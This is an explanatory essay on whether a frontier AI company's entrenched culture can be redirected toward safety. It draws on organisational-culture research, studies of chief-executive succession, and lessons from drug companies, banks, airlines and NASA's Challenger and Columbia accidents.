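# Can an AI developer's culture be redirected toward safety once it is entrenched?

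## What corporate culture is, and when it counts as entrenched or redirected

Corporate culture is the set of shared values and norms from which a company's members learn what behaviour their colleagues expect, whatever the written policy says. Companies that have caused disasters often promise to change their culture. Whether a company can do so matters for frontier AI companies (also called frontier labs), which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of the safety of their systems still rests on voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached set danger limits. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the reviewers also found such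 a gap between what leaders said and what the companies did that they called stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice. The institute is not neutral. It has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the pledges were public, and if a company can revise its written commitments that easily, a good deal depends on its habits and on whether anyone can redirect them toward safety once they are entrenched.

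### Three levels of culture

Charles O'Reilly and Jennifer Chatman (1996) defined corporate culture as "shared values and norms that define appropriate attitudes and behaviors" for an organisation's members. Li, Liu and colleagues adopt that definition in *Set in Stone*, a large statistical study of how long company cultures last. They explain that no employment contract can cover every situation in advance, so employees rely on their sense of how people in the company behave in the situations it leaves out. In *Corporate Culture as a Theory of the Firm*, Gorton and Zentefis (2020) go further and argue that firms exist because shared norms sometimes organise production more efficiently than detailed contracts could. Many safety decisions also arise where no rule quite fits, such as what to do about an odd test result shortly before a launch.

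The management scholar Edgar Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided culture into three levels by how easily an outsider can see them. The most visible level is artifacts, such as office layout, organisation charts, published lists of values and the way meetings run. The next is espoused beliefs and values, the principles members cite when they explain themselves. The deepest is basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they regard anyone who doesn't share them as foreign or crazy.

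One of Schein's cases illustrates all three levels. A manager proposes a solution to a problem, and a subordinate knows that it won't work but keeps quiet. A visitor to the meeting would see that nobody objected and could easily mistake the silence for agreement. Suppose, to add to Schein's case, that the company's handbook urges staff to put solving the problem first. That is the espoused value, and the manager sincerely believes it. But the subordinate acts on the assumption that one never embarrasses a superior. It runs so deep that speaking up does not occur to him, and a better handbook would not change that. When the plan fails, the manager asks the subordinate what he would have done differently. The subordinate blames bad luck, because an honest answer would embarrass the manager, who then concludes that the subordinate doesn't care about results. In Schein's version, the manager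 is American and the subordinate comes from a tradition of protecting the boss's face, but one can imagine the same thing in any company where people have watched a colleague suffer for objecting.

### Safety culture, safety climate and process safety

Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) use the safety researcher Frank Guldenmund's definition of safety culture as the parts of an organisation's culture that affect attitudes and behaviour bearing on risk. By that definition, every company has a safety culture, good or bad. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the term approvingly, and its definition includes a commitment to "safety over competing goals and demands" (quoted in *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions*, Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026). The neutral sense is more useful for asking whether a culture has changed, so safety culture here means the part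 of a company's culture that governs how people notice danger, report it and weigh it against speed and cost.

Safety climate is narrower than culture and refers to employees' current perceptions of how much safety matters. Researchers usually measure climate by questionnaire, whereas they study culture through observation and interviews. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, compares climate to a snapshot. A plant's climate may look healthy while the plant runs smoothly, then weaken when production falls behind and someone asks a worker to skip scheduled maintenance. The council treats culture as what remains stable through such changes. One could equally say that how people act when production is late reveals the plant's culture.

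The term "process safety" comes from refineries and chemical plants, where the processing itself can release toxic or flammable material and kill many people at once, as Hopkins (2009) explains in *Thinking about process safety indicators*. Most workplace injuries have more ordinary causes, such as falls, trips and vehicles, so a company's injury rate mainly reflects how well it manages those. Hopkins remarks that nobody in the airline business would judge how safely an airline flies by its rate of staff injuries. Before it exploded, Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia had an impeccable injury record but poor control of its major hazards. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had also misread its injury rates as a sign of process safety before the Texas City explosion.

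For an AI company, the counterpart of process safety is preventing rare, very large accidents, as distinct from the everyday harms of a product in use. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar distinction when it grades companies. It gave Anthropic a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's strategy, research and internal controls for systems that could threaten humanity.

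### How a culture becomes entrenched

In Schein's account, a company's culture starts as one person's belief. When sales fall at a young company, for example, its leader might propose more advertising, which the staff see as a personal opinion they can dispute. If they advertise more and sales recover, and advertising keeps working, the belief becomes a shared value and eventually an assumption, and people forget that anyone ever doubted it.

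Under this mechanism, beliefs harden fastest when experience keeps confirming them, which puts safety at a disadvantage, though Schein does not draw that conclusion. Every release tests a belief in releasing products early, but experience rarely tests a belief in guarding against an accident that may come once in thirty years. The safety belief can take hold only through what Schein calls social validation, in which members reinforce one another's conviction without proof from results.

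Hiring then brings in more people who share the founders' beliefs. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, modelled how managers screen for people who see things as they do, while applicants seek out managers they agree with. A culture can therefore form without anyone intending it. The model predicts a stronger culture in firms that are older and more successful, leave important decisions to employees, and have a manager with strong beliefs. OpenAI and Anthropic are young, but they otherwise fit this description rather well.

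Employees who don't fit a company's culture tend to leave. Li and colleagues combined LinkedIn job histories with survey data on values in immigrant employees' countries of origin, and found that employees whose values were further from their employer's were more likely to leave. Country of origin is a crude proxy for a person's beliefs, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Employees who stay come to share their colleagues' beliefs, because they learn from the same experiences under the same managers.

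A culture is entrenched when hiring, promotion, departures and habit reproduce it even after leaders or circumstances have changed. Once these processes are running, ordinary staff turnover does not dilute the culture, because each replacement has been selected in the same way. The lasting effect of a company's first values and conditions is called its founding imprint. Li and colleagues detected this imprint even in companies whose founders had left.

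### Why it persists

Economists have explained this persistence in three ways, each with a different lesson for reformers. Crémer (1993), in *Corporate Culture*, treated culture as a stock of knowledge: the language, facts and simple rules that employees share and outsiders lack. This knowledge helps people in different departments anticipate each other's actions. To change it, a company has to alter words and rules across its divisions at roughly the same time, while work continues. If a safety team alone adopts a new vocabulary of risk, the product teams may no longer understand the safety team.

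In a 1990 essay, David Kreps treated corporate culture as reputation. A company cannot specify in advance how it will act in situations nobody foresaw, so employees judge by its past conduct. If a company is known for punishing people who bring bad news, a new chief executive who says bad news is welcome inherits that reputation. Employees revise their expectations gradually, and they have little reason to believe the new chief executive until several of them have brought bad news without being punished.

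Van den Steen defines culture as shared beliefs about the best way of doing things. Selection and common experience produced those beliefs, so changing them takes either a large turnover of people or an event disruptive enough to discredit them.

Even an entrenched culture can change. Li and colleagues cite research on national cultures by Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, which used temperature and drought data from the years 500 to 1900. Traditions were less likely to last where the climate varied across generations, presumably because inherited habits were less useful there. Li and colleagues suggest by analogy that a major technological disruption or regulatory overhaul may loosen a company's culture. AI companies face constant disruption, so their cultures may be easier to loosen, but the analogy gives no reason to expect a loosened culture to move toward safety.

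### How researchers measure change, and how the measures mislead

Surveys are cheap and easy to repeat, but Schein (1999), in *Sense and Nonsense about Culture and Climate*, objected that a questionnaire covers only what its designer thought to ask, and that it captures climate but not the assumptions underneath it. When good scores accompany good performance, the cause may be forceful management rather than the norms the survey asked about. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) found a statistical connection between climate scores and safety behaviour, but concluded that the path from climate to behaviour to accidents is less clear-cut than researchers commonly assume.

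Researchers compare culture across thousands of companies by analyzing text. Li and colleagues used machine learning to build a dictionary of words associated with five values (innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork). They then scored the question-and-answer part of earnings calls, where executives answer investors and analysts, and added the five scores together. They acknowledge that the calls follow a fixed format, so a stable score might only reflect that a company's calls sound alike from year to year. But they argue that what executives choose to disclose varies with circumstances, and they get consistent results from employee reviews on the website Glassdoor.

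That is a fair answer to the worry about format, but it leaves two gaps that matter more for safety. The five values don't include safety, and a company's total can stay the same when its executives talk more about innovation and less about integrity. Employees who review the company have less reason to flatter it, but they choose whether to write, and those with a grievance may be the most eager to do so. Earnings-call scores also begin only in 2002, after most of the companies were founded, so Li and colleagues had to measure "initial" culture at the stock-market listing, a median of nine years after founding for the companies whose dates they had.

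Hopkins argues that an accident rate is meaningful only if the events are frequent enough to count. An industry may have a meaningful annual fatality rate while a single site goes for years without a death, and catastrophes at any one site are rarer still. A long period without accidents therefore proves little, and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that it can breed complacency. Hopkins recommends counting more common precursors, such as leaks. He also separates measures of activity, such as the share of equipment tests done on time, from measures of results, such as the share of equipment that failed. A company can do its tests on time and still have a lot of faulty equipment.

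Precursor counts in turn depend on people's willingness to report. Beckel and colleagues describe a study of treatment errors in which teams that felt safe speaking up reported far fewer errors when they also gave safety a high priority, while teams that did not feel safe reported the same number whatever their priorities, so their counts were uninformative. Enforcement records have a similar flaw because fines depend on where a regulator chose to look, and a clean record provides almost no evidence if the regulator has few powers or inspectors.

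### Three tests of a redirected culture

Given these weaknesses, the better evidence is conduct that would be hard to explain if the culture had not changed. A company's culture counts here as redirected toward safety if it passes three tests:

1. Employees report bad news, and the company acts on it.
2. Costly decisions go safety's way.
3. Both continue after the leader or the outside pressure has gone.

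The reporting test draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency's list of ten traits of a good safety culture, which the FAA has adopted. Two of these traits are that staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation and that the organisation promptly resolves the problems it finds. Both matter, because staff soon stop reporting problems if nothing is done about them. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what past disasters imply for AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list cultures of "no bad news" and relentless rush among the preconditions of disaster that they consider widespread in information technology. A written policy is not enough to show that a company passes the test. For example, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement.

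The cost test follows from the FAA's phrase about competing goals. Delaying a product while a rival is ahead, or turning down a large contract, is better evidence that a company values safety than a training day or a new committee. Any company can afford those, including one that only wants to appear to value safety. One still has to check that the company had no commercial reason for the delay or refusal.

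The persistence test is the hardest to pass. People may behave better only because a regulator is watching or a determined chief executive insists on it. For the new conduct to last without that pressure, hiring, promotion and habit must sustain it, which means that the new culture must itself become entrenched. The test has no natural cut-off in years, but it cannot be applied while a company is still under its reforming leader or a regulator's order.

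Outsiders who apply the tests will tend to see failures more clearly than successes, because an ignored warning may end up in an inquiry report, while one that managers heeded usually leaves no public record.

### Is culture a lever at all?

Some experts think reformers should leave culture alone. The management writer Peter Drucker advised companies in 1991 to use their culture rather than try to change it. Schein held that managers should aim to improve effectiveness, and should start a culture programme only after showing that culture stands in the way. He gave the example of teamwork in American companies, where even well-designed team-building had small and temporary results because the reward system remained individualistic. By contrast, the Singapore Economic Development Board, a government agency, judged managers' potential partly by their ability to create a team, with results Schein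 considered striking. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that incentives shape culture, and that they often pull effort toward better functionality and away from safety work, which people see as a source of cost and delay. If so, a reformer would do better to change the bonus scheme or give someone the power to stop a release.

This seems right as an argument against slogans and workshops. It is less convincing as a case for ignoring culture, because the executives who would choose the new incentives were themselves selected by the company. Employees also interpret incentives in the light of experience, so a bonus for reporting hazards will do little if they expect to be punished for the report later. Schein himself interpreted the Singapore case as showing that culture is embedded in the reward system, which makes changing the rewards one way of changing the culture. A company passes the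 three tests if it still acts on bad news and gives up revenue for safety ten years after the regulator has left, whether the change came from a new pay scheme or new beliefs.

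## How much new chief executives change a company's culture

A board that wants a different culture often starts by replacing the chief executive. If culture depended mainly on the leader, this would change it greatly, but the next leader could undo the change. Statistical studies of large samples suggest that new chief executives usually change a company's culture only modestly, and the largest study found that the change fades within a few years. All of these studies measured general values such as innovation and teamwork, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety.

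### How long differences between companies last

In the largest study, *Set in Stone*, Li and colleagues scored 6,917 listed companies between 2002 and 2021 on the five values they could detect in earnings calls. Each year they sorted the companies into four groups by total score and then followed each group for ten years. On average, the top group fell from 23.0 to 20.1 and the bottom group rose from 8.8 to 12.0. About three fifths of the gap therefore remained after a decade, and most of the narrowing came in the first few years. The gap would have narrowed somewhat even if no culture had changed, because a company can land in the top group through one unusually upbeat year of calls.

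Researchers separated the company's influence from the chief executive's using a variance decomposition, which divides the differences in a set of scores among possible sources. In a sample of 2,587 companies, 86% of the explained variation was associated with the company, 13% with the chief executive and 1% with the calendar year. The model explained about three quarters of all the variation.

The split between company and chief executive is less certain than it looks. Most chief executives in the data led only one company, and many companies had the same chief executive throughout, so the two effects are hard to separate. Taken alone, the company accounts for 61% of the variation in scores and the chief executive for 60%. Li and colleagues therefore turned to 117 chief executives who had led more than one company, and to the 122 companies where they had worked. In this sample, the company's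 share was 95% and the chief executive's 1%. The sample separates the two effects better, but it is small, and these chief executives may have fitted their new companies unusually well because the boards that hired them knew their records.

### What a variance decomposition can prove

It is tempting to read "86%" as the chance that an attempt to change a culture will fail. A small invented example shows why that is wrong. Suppose ten companies each have one chief executive and then another:

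| Companies | Score under the first chief executive | Score under the second |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 20 | 20 |
| Four | 10 | 10 |
| One | 10 | 20 |

The average of the twenty scores is 15.5. Squaring each score's distance from that average and adding up the results gives a total variation of 495. Nine of the companies' scores never change, so all the variation within companies comes from the tenth. Its average is 15, and it is 5 points away from that in each period, which contributes 25 + 25 = 50. The other 445, or 90%, comes from lasting differences between companies. The result looks much like the one in the real data, even though one company has gone from the bottom of the scale to the top under a new chief executive.

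If all ten companies had moved to the opposite end of the scale, each would have averaged 15 and the company's share would have been zero. A high share for the company therefore rules out the possibility that new chief executives routinely transformed these companies, but it doesn't show that a company cannot change. It also combines companies that tried to change and failed with companies that did not want to change, so a reformer can't use it to learn how often companies that try succeed.

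The company's share may also include things that aren't culture. Tse-Chun Lin, who discussed the paper by Li and colleagues at a conference in May 2026, pointed out that a company in a heavily regulated sector might look cautious only because the rules require it. Companies seldom change industry, so the calculation credits any such effect to the company. Lin's point is fair, but this effect probably doesn't explain most of the result. Industry, calendar year and measurable traits such as size and debt together explained only 32% of the variation, and large gaps between companies persisted after Li and colleagues controlled for them.

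At the same conference, Li and colleagues presented a count of large, lasting changes, which were rare. They ranked companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies of all sizes, in twenty bands, and looked for moves of at least five bands that did not revert for at least three years. Between 2002 and 2021 they found 59 such moves for the better and 57 for the worse. Even if every move belonged to a different company, that would be fewer than one in twenty of the 2,587 companies in the variance decomposition.

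### What follows a change of chief executive

Li and colleagues also compared companies that changed chief executive with companies that did not. Over 1,727 successions, the average culture score rose soon after the new chief executive arrived and then returned to its earlier level within a few years. Innovation and respect accounted for the visible part of the rise. They ran similar comparisons for particular kinds of succession and for other upheavals:

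| Event | Cases | What happened to the culture score |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive left over poor performance | 410 | Shifted for two years, reversed in the third |
| Chief executive died, fell ill or retired | 1,496 | Little change |
| Outsider became chief executive | 319 | Small change in the first year, gone from the second |
| Non-founder succeeded a founder | 193 | No significant change |
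| Financial distress | 4,028 | Little change |
| Company emerged from bankruptcy | 217 | Marked fall, but not statistically significant |
| Accounting fraud | 190 | No significant change |
| Stock-market listing | 374 | No significant change |

The first row is the most discouraging for reformers. When a chief executive leaves over poor performance, the board presumably wants change. The culture score did change for two years, but it then returned to where it had been, even when half or three quarters of the other top executives also left.

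In the later slides, Li and colleagues also estimated that when a company's score departs from its own long-run average, about 39% of the departure remains a year later. At that rate, 15% would remain after two years and 6% after three. This helps to explain the reversals in the table, though the estimate describes ordinary fluctuations and a determined reform might last longer.

Averaging over successions can hide the effects of chief executives, because some improve a culture while others damage it. This cannot fully explain the small average effect, however, because a variance decomposition counts changes in either direction, and the chief executive's share was small there too.

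A more serious worry is that the scores come from earnings calls, and a succession changes who speaks on them. A new chief executive who talks a lot about innovation for a year or two could produce the whole rise without anyone in the company behaving differently. Lin objected more generally that earnings calls are public relations events.

Accounting fraud, the event in the table closest to a corporate disaster, had no detectable effect on the scores. With 190 cases, though, only a fairly large change would have been detectable. Even the marked fall in scores across the 217 companies that went bankrupt was not statistically significant.

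For the stock-market listings, Li and colleagues used employee reviews from up to five years before and after. Their result seems to conflict with *The Value of Corporate Culture*, in which Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found that publicly traded companies are less able to sustain integrity. They could both be right, because a fall in integrity may not show in the total, and a difference between listed and unlisted companies may take more than five years to appear. Following the same companies through a listing isolates its effect better, but integrity matters more for safety than the total does.

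### Why a new leader's influence might fade

One explanation is that boards choose people who already fit the culture. To test this, Li and colleagues inferred chief executives' attitudes to uncertainty from the countries where their surnames originated. Companies with high culture scores tended to appoint people whose ancestry suggested a dislike of uncertainty. When a chief executive had died, fallen ill or retired, a successor whose inferred attitude differed from the predecessor's was more likely to leave within three years, by about two percentage points for each quartile of difference.

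A surname is a very rough guide to values, and the culture score accounted for less than 1% of the differences among incoming chief executives. In their slides, Li and colleagues found the matching mainly after the previous chief executive had left because of poor performance. If that is right, boards look for a familiar type of leader when they might be expected to want a different one.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Stuck in the past* (2019) describes research in which new leaders brought the culture of their previous jobs with them, sometimes proposing obsolete solutions to new problems. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that chief executives who came from companies with high culture scores went on to run companies with higher research spending and better ratings for product safety and quality. The link with safety ratings was statistically weak and based on only three years of data.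 Still, the findings suggest that a new chief executive may change what a company does without changing its culture score.

### A second study finds a modest effect

*Steering the Intangible Wheel* (Li, Chen and Shen, 2024) attributed somewhat more influence to chief executives. It used employee reviews to measure cultural change at S&P 1500 companies and found that chief executives had a modest effect, larger than the industry's but smaller than the company's. Successions also led to modest change, which was weaker when the company needed a turnaround and when the previous chief executive kept some influence.

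The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because one explains the level of culture and the other explains changes in it. In the invented example above, the successions account for only 10% of the variation in scores. But nine companies' scores stayed the same and one changed by ten, so the single successful succession accounts for all of the change. A chief executive can therefore matter quite a lot to changes within a company even if chief executives explain little of the difference between companies. The source of the data seems to matter less. When Li and colleagues repeated their calculation with employee reviews, the company's share was 93% and the chief executive's 6%.

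The two studies do seem to disagree about companies in trouble. Li and colleagues saw a temporary shift after chief executives left because of poor performance, whereas *Steering the Intangible Wheel* reports less change in turnarounds. But these categories only partly overlap, since a board can dismiss a chief executive from a company that is not in crisis. A chief executive fighting for a company's survival may also have little time for its values.

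The two studies agree about predecessors. Li and colleagues found no significant change when a non-founder took over from a founder, and suggested that founders may pick like-minded successors. Co-founders still run OpenAI and Anthropic, and a successor they chose, who reported to a board they sat on, would be poorly placed to change much.

### General values and safety

Neither study measured safety culture. Executives can talk about quality and teamwork on every call while engineers keep quiet about a defect, and a company could learn to act on bad news without its executives mentioning respect any more often. So the evidence shows that general values are hard to shift, but we can only infer that the handling of danger is too. That inference is reasonable if the same hiring, promotion and habits sustain both, but weaker if safety depends more on particular procedures and powers, which a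 chief executive can change by order.

Of the five values, integrity is probably the closest to safety, because reporting a problem requires honesty. Chief executives also mattered most for integrity in the full sample, where Li and colleagues attributed 19% of its explained variation to them, compared with 10% for quality. But among companies whose chief executives had moved, the figure for integrity was only 2%. These results are only a weak hint that leaders have more influence over honesty than over other values.

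### The success rates people quote

The studies so far cover all successions, including those where nobody was trying to change the culture. *Changing an organisation's culture* (Smith, 2003) summarised 59 change efforts that had culture change as an objective and found a low success rate. Failure was most closely associated with ineffective leadership and a clash with the existing culture. Success was more likely when people saw the sponsors as mid-level rather than senior executives, which does not fit the view that culture change must start at the top. Manageable projects also did better, so the reason may be that mid-level executives take on smaller projects.

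Accounts of successful efforts to change culture most often cited statistics, while accounts of unsuccessful ones usually relied on opinions. The successes and failures in this sample may therefore differ partly in what people measured.

The commonly cited success rate for culture change is 19%. It appears, for example, in Approach Services' *7 Reasons Why 81% of Cultural Changes Fail*, a business blog post that attributes it loosely to change-management research. The post is hard to trust because its title gives 81% as the failure rate for culture change, while its text gives 81% as the highest success rate for any kind of change. A success rate also means little unless we know who judged success, by what standard and how long afterwards.

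The broader claim that 70% of change programmes fail has even less evidence behind it. The management scholar Mark Hughes examined five published versions of it in 2011 and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them. Similar figures often concern something other than culture. *Diagnosing and Changing Organizational Culture*, a management book, reports that as many as three quarters of programmes such as downsizing and strategic planning fail, and attributes many of those failures to neglect of culture. *Culture's role in enabling organizational change*, from the consultancy Strategy&, reports a survey in which about half of transformation initiatives achieved and sustained their goals, but the survey also covers change of all kinds. None of these figures gives the odds that a company will change its safety culture. Smith's finding of a low success rate is the most relevant, and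 it supports pessimism but not a specific estimate.

### Microsoft, Morgan Stanley and Uber

Li and colleagues mention two of the well-known exceptions, both from Gorton and Zentefis: Satya Nadella, who fostered more innovation at Microsoft, and James Gorman, who cultivated a more collaborative culture at the bank Morgan Stanley. Both examples are plausible, but people tend to remember the culture changes that coincided with commercial success.

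One small study found no support for the idea, suggested by Microsoft's reputation, that a company's culture changes more when it gets a new chief executive. Zhu's *CEO turnover and cultural change* used employee reviews from 2008 to 2018 to compare Microsoft, Google and Apple, which all changed chief executive, with Amazon, Netflix and Facebook, which did not. Six companies are too few to settle the question, and grouping Microsoft with Google and Apple could hide a real change at Microsoft. Becoming more innovative or collaborative is also different from becoming safer, and may be easier because it need not reduce sales.

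Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, stepped down after building a culture that critics called aggressive and macho, and Dara Khosrowshahi replaced him as chief executive. Li and colleagues recount that a year into the job, Khosrowshahi acknowledged that the culture was changing far more slowly than he had hoped. In 2019 Uber was still warning investors that its workplace culture was a business risk. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, and two years is a short time to change a culture. But Uber was close to the best case for change from the top, because its new leader had an obvious mandate and was replacing a founder whose conduct had become a liability.

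### Whether unstable conditions make change easier

Giuliano and Nunn's finding that traditions fade where conditions are unstable may help explain when exceptions occur, but the evidence that companies behave the same way is mixed. Li and colleagues found that the large changes they counted seemed to accompany broader shifts in a company's organisation or operating environment, though they relied partly on anecdotes. Lin likewise expected change to come mostly from outside, through new technology, regulation or a crisis that weakens resistance. But financial distress and fraud made little difference to the scores, and the calendar year explained only 1% of the variation, even though the period included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. That 1% reflects only movements that all companies shared, so the companies worst affected may still have changed more.

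The two sets of findings are consistent if culture depends on whether a change in conditions lasts. A company that survives a bad year and returns to the same market has little reason to give up its habits, but one that faces new rules or a new technology for a decade has more reason to. A new chief executive would then have the best chance of changing a culture when the company's circumstances were also changing permanently, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the executive or the circumstances had changed it.

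## What accidents, crises and safety programmes change, and for how long

Li and colleagues found that financial distress and accounting fraud barely changed companies' culture scores, but those scores were based on how executives talk to investors. Studies of companies after an accident or crisis find clearer changes but differ on how long they last. Drug companies became more cautious after serious errors and then relaxed. Banks that did badly in one financial crisis did badly in the next, but airlines and rocket makers seemed to learn from their failures. Companies can also try to improve safety without waiting for an accident, but most studies of such programmes measure attitudes over a few months.

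### How drug companies' caution faded

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied all 146 companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of these, 48 had a serious error. Such an error could lead a company to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, or lead the Food and Drug Administration to refuse approval or require a boxed warning on a drug's label.

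*On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (UT Austin News, 2016) describes a study that used patent applications to measure companies' attention to innovation, and tests of drugs and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials to measure their attention to safety. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more testing. Their attention to safety then declined, and the activities that replaced it led to further errors. The researchers attributed the decline to staff turnover, complacency after a quiet period, reorganisation, pressure from investors and new executives.

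Patents are valuable to a drug company, so a company that forgoes some in order to test more is giving up something valuable for safety. These companies seem to have done so for a while, but the change did not last. Their testing could have risen and fallen this way even if their culture had never changed, because a company whose drug has just received a boxed warning may run more trials to satisfy the regulator and then stop. A kinder explanation is that some of the decline may have been sensible, since a company that has found and fixed a fault needs fewer tests.

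Polidoro argued that the cycle occurs because safety and other goals compete for a company's attention, and companies that cannot focus equally on both alternate between them. No company in the sample excelled at both at once. If he is right, a good safety record becomes harder to keep over time, because a company's precautions look more like waste the longer it goes without an error.

Companies may forget the lessons of an accident faster when their executives change. Beckel and colleagues describe a study of airlines in 70 countries, which found that airlines with longer-serving chief executives had fewer accidents. But boards also dismiss chief executives after accidents, which would produce the same pattern.

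### Banks that did badly twice

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and banks and hedge funds around the world made large losses. Robert Rubin, then US Treasury secretary, called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years. A much worse one began in 2007, and *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) uses it to test whether banks had learned from the first.

One study looked at 347 American banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006. It compared how far each bank's shares fell from the start of August 1998 to their lowest point that year, 26% on average, with the bank's return from July 2007 to December 2008, an average loss of 31% a year. If banks learn from a crisis, those hit hardest in 1998 should have done relatively well in the later one. If their vulnerability comes from a business model that they keep, they should have done badly again.

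Banks that did badly in 1998 did badly again in the later crisis. If a bank's shares fell 10 percentage points more than another's in 1998, they lost on average 6.6 points a year more in the later crisis. The effect was smaller but still substantial after Fahlenbrach and colleagues controlled for size, borrowing and other traits. They also estimated that a bank whose 1998 return was 12.5 points (one standard deviation) worse was 5 points more likely to fail, when the average chance of failure was 7.5%.

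Most of the effect came from the banks that did worst in 1998. The bottom fifth lost about 23 points a year more than the top fifth in the later crisis, while the groups in between did not differ significantly from the top. The link also held only among banks larger than the median. Large banks may be harder to change, or they may have expected the government to rescue them. The second explanation would suggest an especially strong effect among the very largest banks, which Fahlenbrach and colleagues didn't find.

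A new chief executive made no detectable difference to the link between the two crises. About 43% of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, and the link was similar at the banks that had changed theirs. This fits the finding that new chief executives usually change a company's culture only modestly.

Banks' losses in 1998 did not predict their returns in the calm years of 2005 and 2006, and their returns in 1997 did not predict their losses in the later crisis. So the study seems to have found something specific to crises, rather than just that some banks were always bad investments. With a technique less sensitive to extreme values, the effect kept its size but lost conventional statistical significance in the full sample.

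### Risk culture or business model

It is tempting to conclude that these banks had a reckless culture that survived 1998. Fahlenbrach and colleagues do say that the banks seem not to have become more cautious in their risk culture, but their evidence is mostly about how the banks made money. They compared the 51 banks that were in the bottom third in both crises with the rest:

| | Banks in the bottom third twice | Other banks |
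|---|---|---|
| Short-term funding as a share of liabilities, 1997 | 27% | 9% |
| Short-term funding as a share of liabilities, 2006 | 18% | 8.5% |

Short-term funding is dangerous in a crisis because lenders can refuse to renew it. The 51 banks also had about 30% more leverage before each crisis and had grown much faster in the preceding three years. A bank could do all this without having a particular attitude to danger. It could have understood 1998 and decided that the profits of the next boom were worth another bad crisis. Fahlenbrach and colleagues accept that such a choice might have served shareholders.

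The business model does not fully explain the link between the crises either. Adding short-term funding to the calculation left the link unchanged, and adding growth weakened it by only a quarter. Culture might explain some of the rest, but so might any other lasting trait that was not measured. The study also could not rule out that banks had learned from 1998 and bought assets that seemed safer but turned out to be the wrong ones. That would excuse their choice of assets but not their funding, which remained risky.

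The two readings call for different reforms. If attitudes were the problem, a bank needed different people or norms. But if the problem was the business model, training and speeches would have achieved little while the bank still depended on rapid growth and short-term loans. Richard Fuld, who had led Lehman Brothers through the 1998 crisis, said in March 2008 that the bank had "learned a ton" from it, but Lehman went bankrupt six months later. At Goldman Sachs, an executive who worried about another 1998 got permission in 2004 to fund the bank with longer-term borrowing. Because such borrowing usually costs more, that decision is better evidence of learning than an executive's words.

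### Airlines, mines and rockets

Evidence that learning can last comes mainly from industries where failures are visible and people investigate them. *Learning From Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined accidents and incidents at American commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines generally learned more from errors with varied causes than from errors with similar ones, as measured by the fall in their later accident and incident rates. A mixture of causes leads people to search more deeply, whereas one familiar cause makes it easy to blame the pilot and stop there.

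In a working-paper version of the study, Haunschild (2000) reported that this held only for specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned from other companies' experience and from improvements in technology, possibly because a complex company already has more information than it can easily absorb and so gains more from simple lessons.

Peter Madsen found that American coal mines also learned from disasters. Madsen and Vinit Desai then studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, measuring learning by the success of later launches. These organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and what they learned from failure faded more slowly. It still faded, so the finding conflicts less with the drug study than it may seem to.

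The studies also differ in what they measured. The drug study tracked effort, while the airline and rocket studies tracked results. Suppose an airline replaces a faulty part and rewrites a checklist after an accident. Its managers may stop thinking about the accident within two years, but the new part and checklist remain, so its accident rate can stay lower.

Airlines also have help that the banks lacked. Government investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can require every airline to act on them. Minor incidents are frequent enough to keep reminding people of the danger, whereas the banks had nine years of mostly good results between crises. A fall in an airline's accident rate therefore doesn't prove that its own culture changed, because the airline may rely heavily on the regulator to preserve the lessons of past crashes.

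### NASA from Challenger to Columbia

NASA is the best-documented case of an organisation that improved and then returned to its earlier practices. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working, and managers overruled them.

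After the 1986 Challenger accident, NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years, redesigned the booster joint and created a new safety office at headquarters. An observer in 1988 could reasonably have concluded that NASA was choosing safety even when it was expensive.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

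The board also explained why the reforms after Challenger had not lasted. The safety office lacked the independence that the earlier inquiry had intended, because the programmes that safety staff were supposed to check still funded their work. NASA had also cut the shuttle's budget and workforce during the 1990s, and its managers were working toward a fixed February 2004 deadline for completing a stage of the International Space Station.

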